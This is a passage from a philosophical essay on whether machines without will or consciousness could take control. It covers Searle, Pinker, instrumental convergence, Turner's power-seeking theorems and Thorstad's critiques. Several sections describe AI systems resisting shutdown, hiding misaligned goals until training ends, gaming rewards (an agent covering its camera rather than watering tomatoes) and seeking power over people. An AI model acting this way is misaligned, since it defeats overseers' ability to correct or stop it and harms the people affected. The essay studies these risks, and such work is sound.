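Samuel at least chose the features that his program counted. Nobody writes out the rules that a modern neural network follows, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that people do choose the standard used to judge its outputs during training. A defender of Samuel might say that this standard expresses the programmers' intention and that everything else is subsidiary.

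*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis that Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki published in October 2026, shows why we can't always attribute a machine's behaviour to somebody's intention. It distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction a system receives when people use it, and the objective that best describes what it then does. If a phone company trains a system on calls that customers rated highly and instructs it to solve customers' problems, the system might learn to agree with whatever callers say and promise refunds that never arrive, because that also earned high ratings. The engineers didn't specify this behaviour, the managers didn't ask for it, and the callers who gave the ratings didn't know they were teaching it.

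The same distinction also weakens some pessimists' arguments. As the Sienickis point out, training a system with rewards doesn't show that it tries to maximise reward when people use it. Someone who argues that a system will seize power because its training rewarded a certain result makes a mistake much like Samuel's, since both infer the machine's aims from what its designers put in. People have to study a learned system itself to find out what it will do.

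None of this changed Samuel's mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI neither a myth nor a threat to man. Wiener had himself written in a 1952 paper that the dangers of machines didn't come from any independent will. Commenting on that paper, Samuel (1981) thought that this was still correct, though computers had become far more complex, and that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation. But Wiener could become more worried without changing his mind about the will. By 1960 he had seen a machine that improved with practice, and had thought harder about how late people might understand what such machines were doing.

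### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. His argument can be set out in three premises:

1. Superintelligent computers could rise up and destroy us, all by themselves, only if their malicious motivation were real.
2. Without consciousness, no motivation is real.
3. Computers are not conscious. People only design them to behave as if they had a psychology.

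Searle concluded that such an uprising is not a real danger. His second and third premises are controversial, but even if they are true, the argument fails at the first. Searle himself accepted that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that it doesn't matter whether a computer that can fly a plane or win at chess is conscious. He made an exception for malice, saying that if we are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, it matters whether the malice is real. That exception is reasonable, but it applies only to people who are worried about malice.

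Bostrom defines superintelligence in a way that leaves open whether it would be conscious, as MIRI points out in its reply to Searle. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks, unlike Searle, that it could, but says the question seems irrelevant to the concerns of his book. Searle doesn't mention either passage. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made a similar point in a reply to critics of this kind. He wrote that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well the expected results score on whatever measure the designer has specified. A machine could score well on that measure and still make decisions we would consider terrible, because it is hard to write down everything we care about.

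In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Bill Hibbard (2014) listed dangers that require no malice. For a machine that learns from people's approval, altering those people might be easier than earning the approval. Competition could also make people careless about such risks. Hibbard thought Searle had things backwards, because the danger lies in what an AI does. As evidence he quoted Searle's remark that if the inner processes aren't right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". That is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing the project of building an artificial brain, where the inner processes are what matter, but Hibbard's objection doesn't depend on the quotation. He observed that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though its engineers presumably weren't worried that the cars would turn malicious.

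Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess. He argued that to play and win, Garry Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that, say, a knight was threatening his queen, whereas Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. If Searle was right, Kasparov still lost the 1997 match, even though his opponent wasn't literally playing. By the same reasoning, perhaps nothing without consciousness can literally "take control" of a country. The pessimist can give up that phrase, as with "agency", and still predict the same outcome.

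Ned O'Gorman's 2014 review in The Hedgehog Review discusses Searle's comparison between a computer model of a heart and an artificial heart. Only the artificial heart duplicates the power that matters, because it pumps blood. O'Gorman asks whether it can also skip a beat in a moment of terror. Presumably it can't, but the patient stays alive anyway. Searle used the heart to argue that simulating a mind isn't the same as making one, but his test also suggests what a machine would have to duplicate to take control. It would need abilities such as moving money, locking officials out and finding another way when they got back in. Since the money would really have moved, a system that did these things wouldn't be simulating a seizure of power.

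The psychologist Steven Pinker defended a version of the inference that doesn't depend on consciousness. He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and suspected that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto intelligence. This is a better argument than Searle's, because a machine could have real aims that didn't include ruling anybody. MIRI answers that a machine with no wish to dominate might still seek power as a means to some other end, such as calculating more digits of pi.

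### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

More recent writers have tried to avoid choosing between a machine with a will and a machine that only does what people tell it. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject two arguments that favour their own conclusion. One says that AIs will resent years of unpaid work and take revenge, which assumes that they have human emotions. The other says that AIs will keep doing some task until humanity dies as a side effect, never realising that people wanted something else, which treats an AI like a runaway lawnmower. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant, but they fear that it wouldn't care.

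This also weakens Wiener's comparison to fairy tales, in which the magic is dangerous because it takes people literally. A misunderstanding is the easier problem, because people can fix it by explaining themselves better. A clearer explanation won't help if the system already understands what they want and its training has left it pursuing something else.

Their main example is again Kasparov. In 1989 he said a machine would never beat him, and he connected this with intuition and imagination. Seven years later an early version of Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way he called wonderful and extremely human. He was stunned, because he had thought a computer couldn't see so far ahead. He still won that match, partly by working out the computer's priorities and giving it nothing definite to calculate towards, but he lost a year later. Deep Blue had found its moves by searching huge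 numbers of positions and judging them by a fairly crude standard. A talented young player who lost all desire to win would soon stop improving, but Deep Blue never had that desire and played no worse without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov's mistake was to picture a chess machine as a human player with some parts missing.

Kasparov was partly right. The best chess programs now include a neural network that judges a position without looking ahead, which is something like intuition, and they play worse without it. So a capacity that people think of as human may be useful to machines as well. Deep Blue shows only that a will to win isn't needed for chess. We should also be careful about drawing lessons from sceptics who turned out to be wrong, since believers in AI have a poor record too. MIRI's essay discusses a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, many of which put its arrival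 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) argues that people confuse consciousness with intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He imagines a magic wand that makes an AI conscious and changes nothing else. If you waved it over a system about as clever as a mouse, the system would become conscious but no cleverer, and humanity would be no worse off. VanRullen concludes that intelligence directly predicts how dangerous a system is and that consciousness does not.

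The thought experiment shows that consciousness isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, but Searle claimed that it is necessary. To test that claim, we need a second wand that removes consciousness from a very capable system and leaves its capability intact. If such a wand could exist, the system would be as dangerous as before. Searle's defenders would have to say that it couldn't exist, because the capability would disappear along with the consciousness. VanRullen also quotes Russell, who asks us to imagine analysing a program and finding that it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program would also be conscious wouldn't change the prediction, but nobody can yet analyse a large neural network this way.

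VanRullen also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who says that the capabilities and intentions of superintelligent systems will matter most. Bengio seems to use "intentions" to mean something closer to thin agency than to a will, since he says in the same passage that consciousness may not matter to the risk.

The Sienickis give a precise account of how a machine could favour staying in operation without a will. Let *U* be a score for how things turn out, and let *V* be the expected value of *U* if the system follows a certain policy, meaning a rule for choosing its actions. The system's criterion favours staying on over accepting an interruption when

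*V*(stay on) > *V*(stop).

Suppose a system's score, *U*, is 1 if a repair to the grid finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of finishing on time is 0.9 if the system carries on, and 0.6 if the operators interrupt it and take over by hand. Carrying on therefore has the higher expected score, though nothing in the calculation represents fear or pride. Now suppose the system also loses 0.5 whenever it ignores an authorised order to stop. Carrying on then has an expected score of only 0.4, so stopping is the better choice. The machine has no will in either case, so its lack of a will can't be what makes it safe in the second.

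*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a learned system may not act on an incentive that appears in an idealised model, that it may have no way to interfere with the off switch, and that another system might finish the job just as well. The analysis shows that malice isn't needed to explain resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't show that resistance will happen. It also describes gradual handovers, like those in the opening case, which could become permanent without any resistance from the machine. Searle's premise about malice has no bearing on these handovers because they don't involve an uprising.

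### Indirect effects of consciousness

Conscious machines might still behave differently. VanRullen describes one way consciousness might increase the risk and another way it might reduce it.

Consciousness might make a machine kinder. On VanRullen's account, empathy means sharing and understanding what another being feels, and a system that feels nothing can't share a feeling. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano goes further, calling machines without this capacity sociopaths and saying that giving them consciousness is of the utmost priority. On this view, Searle was wrong about which machines are dangerous, because the unconscious ones are those we should fear. But VanRullen says that consciousness is necessary for empathy, not sufficient, and history supports him, since every tyrant so far has been conscious. A conscious machine might also have a very different body from ours, or none,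 so its own feelings might give it little idea of what hurts us.

The other possibility is that very capable machines will have to be conscious, because advanced intelligence requires the same algorithms that produce consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the related suggestion that as AI systems become more general, they will increasingly have the features that some leading theories connect with consciousness, because the problems of achieving general intelligence and consciousness may have overlapping solutions. If so, conscious systems would tend to be the dangerous ones, but not necessarily because of their experiences. The same algorithms could produce both their consciousness and the capabilities that make them dangerous, just as tall children read better than short ones mostly because they are older.

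This possibility is also the best way to repair Searle's argument. If taking control required consciousness, and computers could never be conscious, then computers could never take control. That would be reassuring for a reason unrelated to malice. But it is a prediction about what unconscious machines will be unable to do, and Searle gives no evidence for it in his review. His remark about planes and chess suggests that he expected such machines to perform rather well.

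A machine's beliefs about itself might matter too, as *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* suggests, but people's beliefs about the machine might matter more. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes our tendency to see minds where there are none from deliberately designing signals that trigger it, such as a warm voice or talk of feelings. People who respond to these signals may trust a system with more than they should, whether or not it feels anything. O'Gorman made much the same objection to Searle in 2014. He agreed with Searle that computers have no psychology but wasn't reassured, because we already treat them as if they believed and wanted things.

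### What Samuel and Searle got right

Samuel and Searle were right that the absence of a will bears on responsibility. Searle said it was easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human in sight, and in that case we would blame the programmer. Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes the main point of the review to be that computers are dangerous only insofar as people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. The Sienickis agree that misuse is a separate danger and add that more obedient machines won't prevent it, because the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

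A machine can be dangerous even when nobody misuses it. People who light a campfire in a dry forest may not be misusing fire in any ordinary sense, and they don't intend to burn the forest down, but they are still responsible if it burns. The phone company in the earlier example didn't intend its system to make false promises, but it chose the training method and put the system into use without finding out what it had learned. Samuel tried to locate responsibility by saying that a machine's intentions are really the programmer's. That doesn't work when nobody intended the behaviour, but people are also responsible for what they ought to have checked.

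Responsibility can also be hard to assign for more ordinary reasons. The Sienickis note that it may be spread among developers, managers, operators, regulators and users, and that dangerous activity can fall outside all of their roles. Firms may also release a system early because they expect their competitors to do so. Neither problem goes away if the machine has no will, and the people involved may even be tempted to blame the system.

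Samuel would have objected to that. In 1981 he complained that those who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was right that computers aren't to blame, but Wiener hadn't blamed them. Wiener's 1960 warning was for the people who choose a machine's purpose and start it running, and the owner of the bottle factory should have stopped it.

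## How could a machine seek control without wanting it?

A program that calculates digits of pi needs electricity and computers, which people can take away. Pessimists use observations like this to explain how a machine could seek control while pursuing something else. They start with what happens when a system optimises a score that leaves out something people need. They add that resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, and that most goals favour keeping options open.

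### What the score leaves out

In the same reply to critics in which he dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness", Russell pointed out that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

Suppose a system divides 100 units of water a day between a factory and a town. Its score is the factory's output, which rises with every extra unit of water the factory gets. The score is highest when the factory gets all 100 units and the town gets none. This calculation involves no hostility toward the town, whose water matters to the score only because the factory could use it.

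The owners could add a rule that the town must get at least 30 units. The system would give it exactly 30, even in a heatwave when people need 35. Or they could include the town in the score, but that works only if they give it enough weight. Suppose the factory gets *x* units, both uses have diminishing returns, and the score is √*x* + *w*√(100 − *x*), where *w* is the weight on the town's water. The score is highest when the town gets *w*² units for every unit the factory gets. If *w* is 1, each gets 50. If *w* is 0.5, the town gets 20, and if *w* is 0.1, it gets about one.

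Russell said "often" because the effect occurs only under certain conditions. There has to be a trade-off between the neglected variable and the score. The system wouldn't repaint the factory, for instance, if the colour didn't affect output. The system also has to keep optimising after it reaches a good result. If it settled for any plan that gave the factory 60 units, the town could keep 40.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes a more vivid example of Russell's, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it induces tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its candidate drugs. Thorstad also describes a real but much simpler case, in which researchers rewarded an agent in a small simulated world for having few visibly dry tomatoes. The agent learned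 to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Its score depended on what it could see, and the neglected variable was whether the tomatoes had water.

This explains how a machine could do harm, but not how it could gain control. If someone could open the town's valve by hand, the town would have its water back the same day. Pessimists need to explain why the system would stop people from reaching the valve.

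### The same means for different ends

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. A drive in this sense doesn't require a felt urge, just as most people fill in their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so. Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper.

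Like the system repairing the grid, the system that divides the water is likely to score higher if it stays in operation. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its score to include the town, because it would then divert water from the factory, which counts as a loss by its current score. (A parent would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children for much the same reason, even if she knew she would be perfectly happy afterwards.) More computing power might help the system find a better schedule, and a second reservoir would let the factory make more. The system has these reasons even if its score doesn't mention survival or wealth. A system scored only on the town's water would have similar reasons to stay in operation and acquire another reservoir.

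In his version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that achieving certain intermediate aims would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined an extreme case. A machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

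Not every goal gives a system a reason to keep running or gather more resources. A system whose only goal was to shut itself down would have no reason to stay on, and a system told to fill a hundred bottles would have little use for a second reservoir. Acquiring resources doesn't have to hurt anyone either, since a system could buy them. But a system that pursued only its score would buy them only if taking them were riskier or more expensive, so how it treated people would depend on how well they could defend themselves.

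### Keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments informally, and critics replied that such fears project human ambitions onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to make the claim precise. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state. A policy is optimal if it collects the most reward overall, after each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step into the future. Later rewards count for almost nothing when γ is near 0 and almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1.

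Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they consider many different reward functions, calculate how well an optimal agent could do from that state under each of them, and take the average. In symbols,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

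Suppose a machine has two moves. One leads to shutdown, an end state it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, from which it can reach any of three other end states. Each of the four end states has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the machine gives later rewards so much weight that only the end state matters. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value, so there is a 3/4 chance that the best one lies beyond the junction.

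The expected values also differ. Shutdown's is 1/2, because it is a single draw. The best of the other three values is below *x* only if all three are, which has probability *x*³, so its expected value is 3/4. By the formula above, the shutdown state therefore has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction instead of three, the best end state would lie beyond it with probability 99/100, and the junction's power would be 0.99.

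The result doesn't depend on drawing the values uniformly. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, of which six put the highest number on shutdown and 18 put it on a state beyond the junction. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They also prove that most rearrangements lead a very patient agent away from any particular end state, including shutdown.

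In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game at a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

The theorem isn't true by definition, because the more powerful state isn't always the better choice. In one counterexample from the same paper, one move can lead to three end states and another can lead to only two of them. The first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for most reward functions, and the second is optimal twice as often.

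"Power" in this sense also differs from control, since the agent in the junction example is alone and nobody can resist it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power in this sense would disempower anyone. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

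### What the argument assumes

This argument doesn't depend on consciousness or meaning. The system that divides the water doesn't have to understand what a town is, and the machine at the junction doesn't have to fear being shut down. Even if Searle is right and the machine doesn't understand the numbers it processes, the best end state still lies beyond the junction three times out of four. The argument therefore applies to a machine that wants nothing, as well as to one that wants something other than control.

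But the argument does assume that the system chooses optimally, or close to it, and that its objective is stable. Stability matters because resources gathered today don't help with a goal the system will have dropped by tomorrow. People disagree about whether real systems are coherent enough to keep a stable objective.

The 3/4 in the example also depends on a spread of possible objectives. Suppose designers set the value of shutdown at 0.9 and leave the other three values random. The chance that at least one of those three exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, so shutdown is usually the best choice. How worried we should be depends partly on how reliably designers can do something like this.

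The remaining assumption is that the means are available to the machine. In the example, the machine can choose whether to go to the junction. If its operators make that choice instead, what the machine would have chosen doesn't matter.

### Pinker's two replies

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker says he thinks that knowledge, reasoning and purpose all come down to information, computation and control, in brains as well as in computers, so his argument doesn't rely on any difference in kind between humans and machines. He distinguishes being smart from wanting something by defining intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. Human intelligence came with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, but machine intelligence doesn't have to come with them.

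Omohundro and Bostrom start from an arbitrary goal and ask what would help achieve it. Their argument is compatible with Pinker's correct point that ambition doesn't follow from intelligence. If intelligence is finding new means to a goal, as Pinker says, an intelligent system should notice that resources are useful for most goals. Turner and colleagues wrote partly to answer the charge of anthropomorphism, and their result depends on how the options are arranged, not on anything like a limbic system.

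Pinker has a separate answer to stories about neglected variables, such as one in which a system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He adds that intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so this ability isn't an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

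His point about the AI's stupidity doesn't apply to the example of the factory and the town, where the system misunderstood nothing and its arithmetic was correct. An intelligent system may be excellent at balancing its goals, but that doesn't help people whose needs aren't among them. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a system could know exactly what people meant and still not act on it.

Pinker's point about the designers is more persuasive, because it concerns whether the machine would have the means to take control. He points out that a system with a will to power would be powerless unless people worked to give it control of vast parts of the engineered world. He also notes that advanced societies have cut death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 per cent, because governments and engineers learned from past accidents. This is good evidence about technologies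 that fail often, visibly and on a small scale, but it is less reassuring about a system that fails rarely and gets harder to correct the more people rely on it. In the power station case, the system had done well at each task before officials handed over the next.

Tests might also fail to reveal that a system has the wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with such goals would behave as people wanted for as long as it expected them to penalise it for doing otherwise. The good behaviour would earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce the goals behind it. Once the system detected that training was over, it could seek power more directly. This could happen even if the designers were competent. The paper presents the last step, in which such systems gain enough power to threaten humanity, as speculation.

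### How much power, and at whose expense?

Thorstad thinks that arguments for instrumental convergence conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest, which an argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he likes being paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most of us don't find the idea appealing.

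This is the best objection to the informal argument, and to answer it the pessimist has to say something about the machine's other goals. One answer is that the machine won't have the scruples that keep Thorstad out of the bank. He accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, meaning that they will have goals people would consider undesirable. But a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned, and the strongest claim requires severe misalignment. The system might, for example, give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. The factory example shows how much the degree matters, since people in the town have to ration their water with a weight of 0.5 but have to leave with a weight of 0.1.

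Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large in advanced systems. He tried Russell's example on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm. Thorstad concedes that simple agents have learned the wrong goal. One that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned the goal of collecting keys, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys around. But he thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

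The model's answer counts against the idea that an AI must take every instruction literally and treat it as its only goal. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us. Both sides can therefore agree that the right answer shows the model knows what people consider acceptable.

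Turner's theorems apply to reward functions in general, so the pessimist might cite them here. Thorstad had already challenged such results in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his later paper gives three objections to Turner's. The simplest is that the theorems support the wrong premise. They suggest that a machine would resist shutdown, which matters if it is already trying to disempower people, but they don't show that it would try. A machine that wanted to save the whales would also be better able to do so if it stayed on.

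Another objection uses a thought experiment that Thorstad calls Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states in which the machine only counts sheep, in different ways. The machine can move around this network but can never leave it. If there are nine sheep-counting states and three end states beyond the junction, and all twelve values are independent, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. The reasoning that seemed to show that most machines would avoid shutdown now suggests that most would count sheep for ever. If so, engineers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. But a clever machine might see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, including whether machines would avoid shutdown.

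I think the pessimist should accept that it is wrong.

If the machine's goal concerns the outside world, all nine ways of counting sheep contribute equally little to it, and so does being shut down. The nine states then have the same value, and Dreamland is best only one time in four, as shutdown was. This supports the conclusion, but only by making an assumption about the machine's goal, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary. Thorstad reports a similar result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without substantive assumptions about what they want. Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce the machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

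Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. Suppose a man can help an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, but the man is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

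*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the convergence thesis is partly true but often predicts little, because in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. Someone choosing between a large inheritance and a seat in parliament, for instance, can't decide by asking which gives more power, since that depends on what they want to do. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If this is right, the thesis is most useful in the situation that worries pessimists, and people have a good reason to keep machines out of it.

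### Systems that are trained, and systems that are not optimal

Training might play a role for an AI system similar to that of a moral upbringing for the man in Thorstad's example. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether training would remove the incentive to seek power. They consider an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to does not change the rewards it received in training. The training data are therefore equally consistent with a goal that favours shutdown and a goal that favours avoiding it. A sufficiently patient agent would gain more from the state it can revisit, because it can collect that reward repeatedly.

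Dangerous goals can fit the training data, so training doesn't necessarily rule them out, but this doesn't show that training would produce them. A kind man's upbringing probably never covered the particular old woman he meets, and it is logically compatible with his robbing her, yet we expect his kindness to carry over. Whether a machine's good behaviour carries over in the same way depends on how training generalises, which we can't determine by counting the goals that fit the data.

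In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner later wrote that he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. Like the Sienickis, he now thinks that a system rewarded in training won't necessarily try to maximise reward. If so, we may learn little about trained systems from a theorem about the best way to collect reward. Turner's mathematics is still correct, and he considers the later results informative about systems that choose between plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds each would produce. But those results don't establish whether training creates such systems.

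Those later results drop the assumption that the system chooses optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, require only that a system be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. In one of their examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and chooses B otherwise. Five of its six settings lead to B, even though it isn't optimising anything.

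Suppose the machine at the junction is too limited to compare all four end states, so it looks at two at random and goes to the better one. It will often miss the best end state. But when the values are random, it is equally likely to end up in any of the four, so it still avoids shutdown three times out of four. A bad decision-maker can therefore avoid shutdown as often as a perfect one, although the result still depends on a spread of possible goals.

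Limited systems have less power because they can't use options they don't know about. Turner and colleagues point out that you don't have the power to win the lottery, even though some policy would have you buy the winning ticket, because you don't know which ticket it is. They therefore suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy it knows. In an example with five end states and uniform random values, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. So a machine can gain power just by learning. Pinker would reply that it can't learn about the world much faster than events unfold, because it has to test its ideas against reality. That could give people more time to notice what it is learning to do.

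Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure that chooses A whatever its parameter is. They call it stubborn, and their theorem doesn't apply to it because nothing can retarget it. An engineer might want a machine to be stubborn in this way about shutdown, so that it stopped when told to, whatever its goal was. The mathematics doesn't rule this out. The hard part is training a system to do this while it adapts its behaviour to its goals in almost everything else, and then checking that it would stop.

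## Could the differences prevent a machine from gaining control?

Critics of the success assumption accuse pessimists of treating the supposition that a machine has taken control as evidence that machines can do so. If a machine had taken control, nothing it lacked could have been necessary for taking control. But if machines do lack something necessary, none will ever succeed, and the supposition is empty. Similarly, supposing that a fish has won the Tour de France implies that it didn't need legs to win, but doesn't show that cyclists can do without them.

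The complaint is justified for much of the literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers covered infrastructure, politics or the position of large technology companies. Many described loss of control in terms of machines becoming conscious or self-aware, although neither Bostrom nor Russell thinks the danger depends on that. These weaknesses don't show that the risk isn't real.

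We know that fish have no legs and that pedalling requires them. To dismiss the success assumption in the same way, a critic has to name an ability that machines will always lack and show that nothing could take control without it. How much ability a system needs depends on how it takes control. Seizing a country's power stations against determined opposition would require a great deal, but the system in the power station case needed much less because officials handed over the controls.

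### Is human-level AI impossible?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim of incapacity in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that no computer will ever match the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow. In simplified form, their argument has three premises:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to be a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
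2. To write that software, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics rules out human-level AI, as it rules out an algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether the program will ever finish running. This is a stronger claim than saying that human-level AI is beyond today's technology, as a fusion power station is. They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

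The third premise is plausible if the model has to predict exactly what a particular brain will do. But a machine might reply sensibly to a question without being able to predict the words a particular person would have used. Similarly, a weather model that can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds three weeks from now can still generate a realistic week of Leeds weather.

The first premise is weaker still. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, yet nobody built it by modelling a champion's brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, but for their conclusion to be as certain as they claim, they would also have to exclude routes that nobody has thought of yet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques. The comparison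 with perpetual motion doesn't help them either, because the laws of physics forbid any perpetual motion machine, whereas brains exist and, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, obey those laws. So general intelligence is physically possible, and the only question is whether a computer can have it.

Smith has also made a narrower claim that is easier to test. He says in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but that this doesn't mean it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as human brains do every day. Language is a difficult case for this claim. Nobody has written down all the rules of English, including the ones about when a remark is tactless, yet language models have learned to follow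 most of them from text. Landgrebe and Smith point out that engineers gave AlphaGo carefully packaged examples, and they could say the same of the text, but even when people collect the examples, the model still has to find the rules in them.

Test results are hard to interpret. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI systems had mastered about 200 languages and could beat everyone at Go and the vast majority of people in mathematics and programming competitions, but still lagged behind in other areas. Go and competition problems have fixed rules and clear answers, so success at them is compatible with Smith's claim. Tests that put a program into an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules come closer to what he had in mind. Programs have recently become much better at these games, which counts against his claim. But even a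 perfect score wouldn't show that a program could take control of a country, because nobody in the game is trying to take control back.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine could start runaway self-improvement only with help from people, at least in the early stages. It would have to persuade them to work towards a series of highly complex goals, which only a machine with human-level intelligence could do. They don't think any machine could converse well enough to do this, because human dialogue varies too much for anyone to collect a representative sample for training.

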